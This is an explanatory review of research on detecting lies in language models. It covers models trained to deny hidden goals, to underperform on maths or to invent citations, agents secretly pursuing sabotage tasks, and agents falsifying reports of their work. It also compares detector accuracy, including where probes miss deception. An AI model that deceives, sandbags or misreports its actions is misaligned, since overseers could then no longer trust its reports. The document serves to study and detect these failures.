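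Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build model organisms with better evidence of what the models believed. They wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected a model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had a second model edit the responses for consistency. They removed the prompt and trained the first model on the edited responses. This produced 13 models with seven hidden behaviours among them, such as inventing citations about AI safety or deliberately underperforming on maths questions in English.

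One kind of model believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. Its training data contained no such translations, so they are some evidence that it holds the belief more generally. On held-out questions where gender mattered, models built on one base model acted on the trained belief 60 percent of the time, and those built on a newer one did so 78 percent of the time. The version from Liars' Bench, which believes the user is a man, did so 49 percent of the time.

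Cooney and colleagues kept a denial as an example of lying only if the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Smith and colleagues accept that a written plan to deceive is usually good evidence, but they warn that a detector tested only on such cases might recognise no other kind of deception. They also expect that future models may deceive without writing down a plan.

The table compares three detectors on prompted and trained lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. All figures are medians.

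| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Balanced accuracy: trained | AUROC: prompted | AUROC: trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier that uses replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROC of 0.75 shows that both probes still carried some information about trained lies. Much of the fall in balanced accuracy probably came from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chatbot replies. A language model that read the reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected the lies by looking at the same reasoning.

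They also gave an untrained model the hidden-gender prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on these prompted denials, so its poorer results on the trained models seem to come from the training. Prompting a model to lie may therefore produce a different internal state from training it to tell the same lie.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a limit built into any such test. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must first show what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting, and it may leave out the lies that developers most need to catch.

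### A much larger constructed set

Four months later, probes did much better on most of the same hidden behaviours. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a falsehood. They mostly labelled a statement as a falsehood if it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. About three-quarters of the conversations came from existing datasets, to which they added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. The reply "No" is false after an honest answer, as is "Yes" after a deceptive one. Combining answers and replies this way gave them many examples in which the last word alone doesn't reveal the label.

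The researchers trained several kinds of probe on this set, including some that combine activity from many parts of a model. The table shows how well the probes detected other kinds of lies and how the researchers labelled those lies.

| Test cases | Basis of the label | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents that secretly pursue a second task | Researchers assigned the task, and a language model marked the steps that served it | Up to 0.987 |
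| Wrong answers after a misleading hint | Without the hint, the model had given a different answer ten times out of ten | Close to 1 for Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters |
| Chinese models' answers on sensitive political topics | A language model from another developer judged whether they were false | At least 0.98, except on the smallest model |
| Denials of a hidden goal | Training, confirmed by the model's written reasoning | 0.63 to 0.997 |

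The agent tests come closest to how a company might use a probe. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". On the largest Qwen model, at a 1 percent false alarm rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a strong language model that read the agent's actions. But the researchers had told the agents to pursue the second task, so the result is good evidence about instructed sabotage and weaker evidence about an agent that adopts a harmful goal by itself.

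Performance on these tests kept improving as Hollinsworth and colleagues added training examples, up to the full set. In contrast, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* that monitors tuned on synthetic transcripts carried over to more realistic tasks but stopped improving early.

The political answers are the nearest to natural failures, because the researchers didn't ask the models to lie. The same models sometimes answered truthfully, which suggests they had the relevant knowledge. Still, a model could repeat an official position out of habit, without believing it is false. The test also included only answers the judge considered almost certainly false or almost certainly true, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

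For the hidden-goal test, the researchers asked each model about a goal it had and about goals it lacked, and hid its reasoning from the probe. They used seven of the behaviours from Cooney and colleagues and added an eighth by training a new model to recommend a fictional company called Bird Labs to business customers. The AUROC was above 0.9 on five of the eight behaviours. The gain over the earlier probes can't be attributed entirely to the constructed data, because the new probes also had different designs and the researchers chose the test cases differently.

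A simpler method did just as well on this test. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how likely it was to say "No" compared with "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The models may seldom have answered "No", but they were more likely to do so when they had lied. That may not be true of a model that has learned to hide its lies more thoroughly.

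The Bird Labs model also shows how hard it is to interpret a probe's negative result. The prompt specifies whether the user is a business customer or a free one. When a business customer asks, the model denies its goal and the probe flags 94 percent of the denials. With free customers, the model behaves like the original and denies having the goal in much the same words, but the probe flags only 2 percent, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not believe it has the goal when it talks to free customers. If so, the denial is sincere and the probe is right not to flag it. But an auditor who tested the model as a free customer would conclude that it was harmless.

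The probe did worst on the model that underperforms at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. Once they put an example of its underperformance into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, and they support it with another tool for interpreting internal activity. However, Cooney and colleagues had kept only denials where the model's reasoning showed it believed it had the goal, and this model had reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of held-out maths questions. When a probe and a label disagree about what a model believes, either could be wrong, and nobody has an independent way to tell which.

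### Deception that nobody asked for

Agents in ordinary use can provide better evidence of what they believe than chatbots do, because they act as well as speak. If an agent deletes a file and then removes the deletion from the log, it presumably knows it deleted the file. Smith and colleagues see this as a reason to study real behaviour, but warn that real cases often have more possible explanations than staged ones. In 2025 they also thought it quite possible that models didn't yet deceive strategically in natural settings.

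*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on runs by Gemini agents under pressure, labelled by whether the agents were judged to have falsified something. The probe's AUROC for falsification was 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when the threshold was set for 1 percent. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many deceptive runs at the thresholds a company could use in practice.

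The researchers replayed Gemini's runs through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activity instead of Gemini's. This is useful for monitoring a model whose internals are secret, but the probe can detect only what another model can recognise from the transcript. If two Gemini agents produced identical transcripts, but one made a false report by mistake and the other on purpose, the probe would have to score them the same.

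In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Engadget) adds that OpenAI will look for the root cause and reward correct behaviour when training later models.

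These tests may have produced the kind of natural case that researchers lack. A tester can label an agent's report false by comparing it with the log of the agent's actions, without constructing an example. Labelling the report deceptive requires more evidence. If the model's false reports exaggerated its work far more often than they understated it, losing count would not explain the pattern well. But the model could also have learned to exaggerate because its training rewarded reports of success, without any plan to mislead.

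The press accounts contain no transcripts, counts, or explanation of how OpenAI distinguished deception from error, so outside researchers can't use them to train a detector. The false tool records from the Hugging Face incident are better documented because investigators could read the agents' reasoning alongside them, but nearly all of those agents were copies of one model.

If an agent claims it ran 40 tests and its log shows 12, developers can easily label the report false, but they also have less need for a deception detector in that case. They could use such cases to test a probe, then rely on it where no log exists, such as when a model states what it intends to do next. The probe's record on false reports would be their best evidence that it works, but they would still be assuming that a model's internal activity is similar when it misreports its actions and when it hides its plans.
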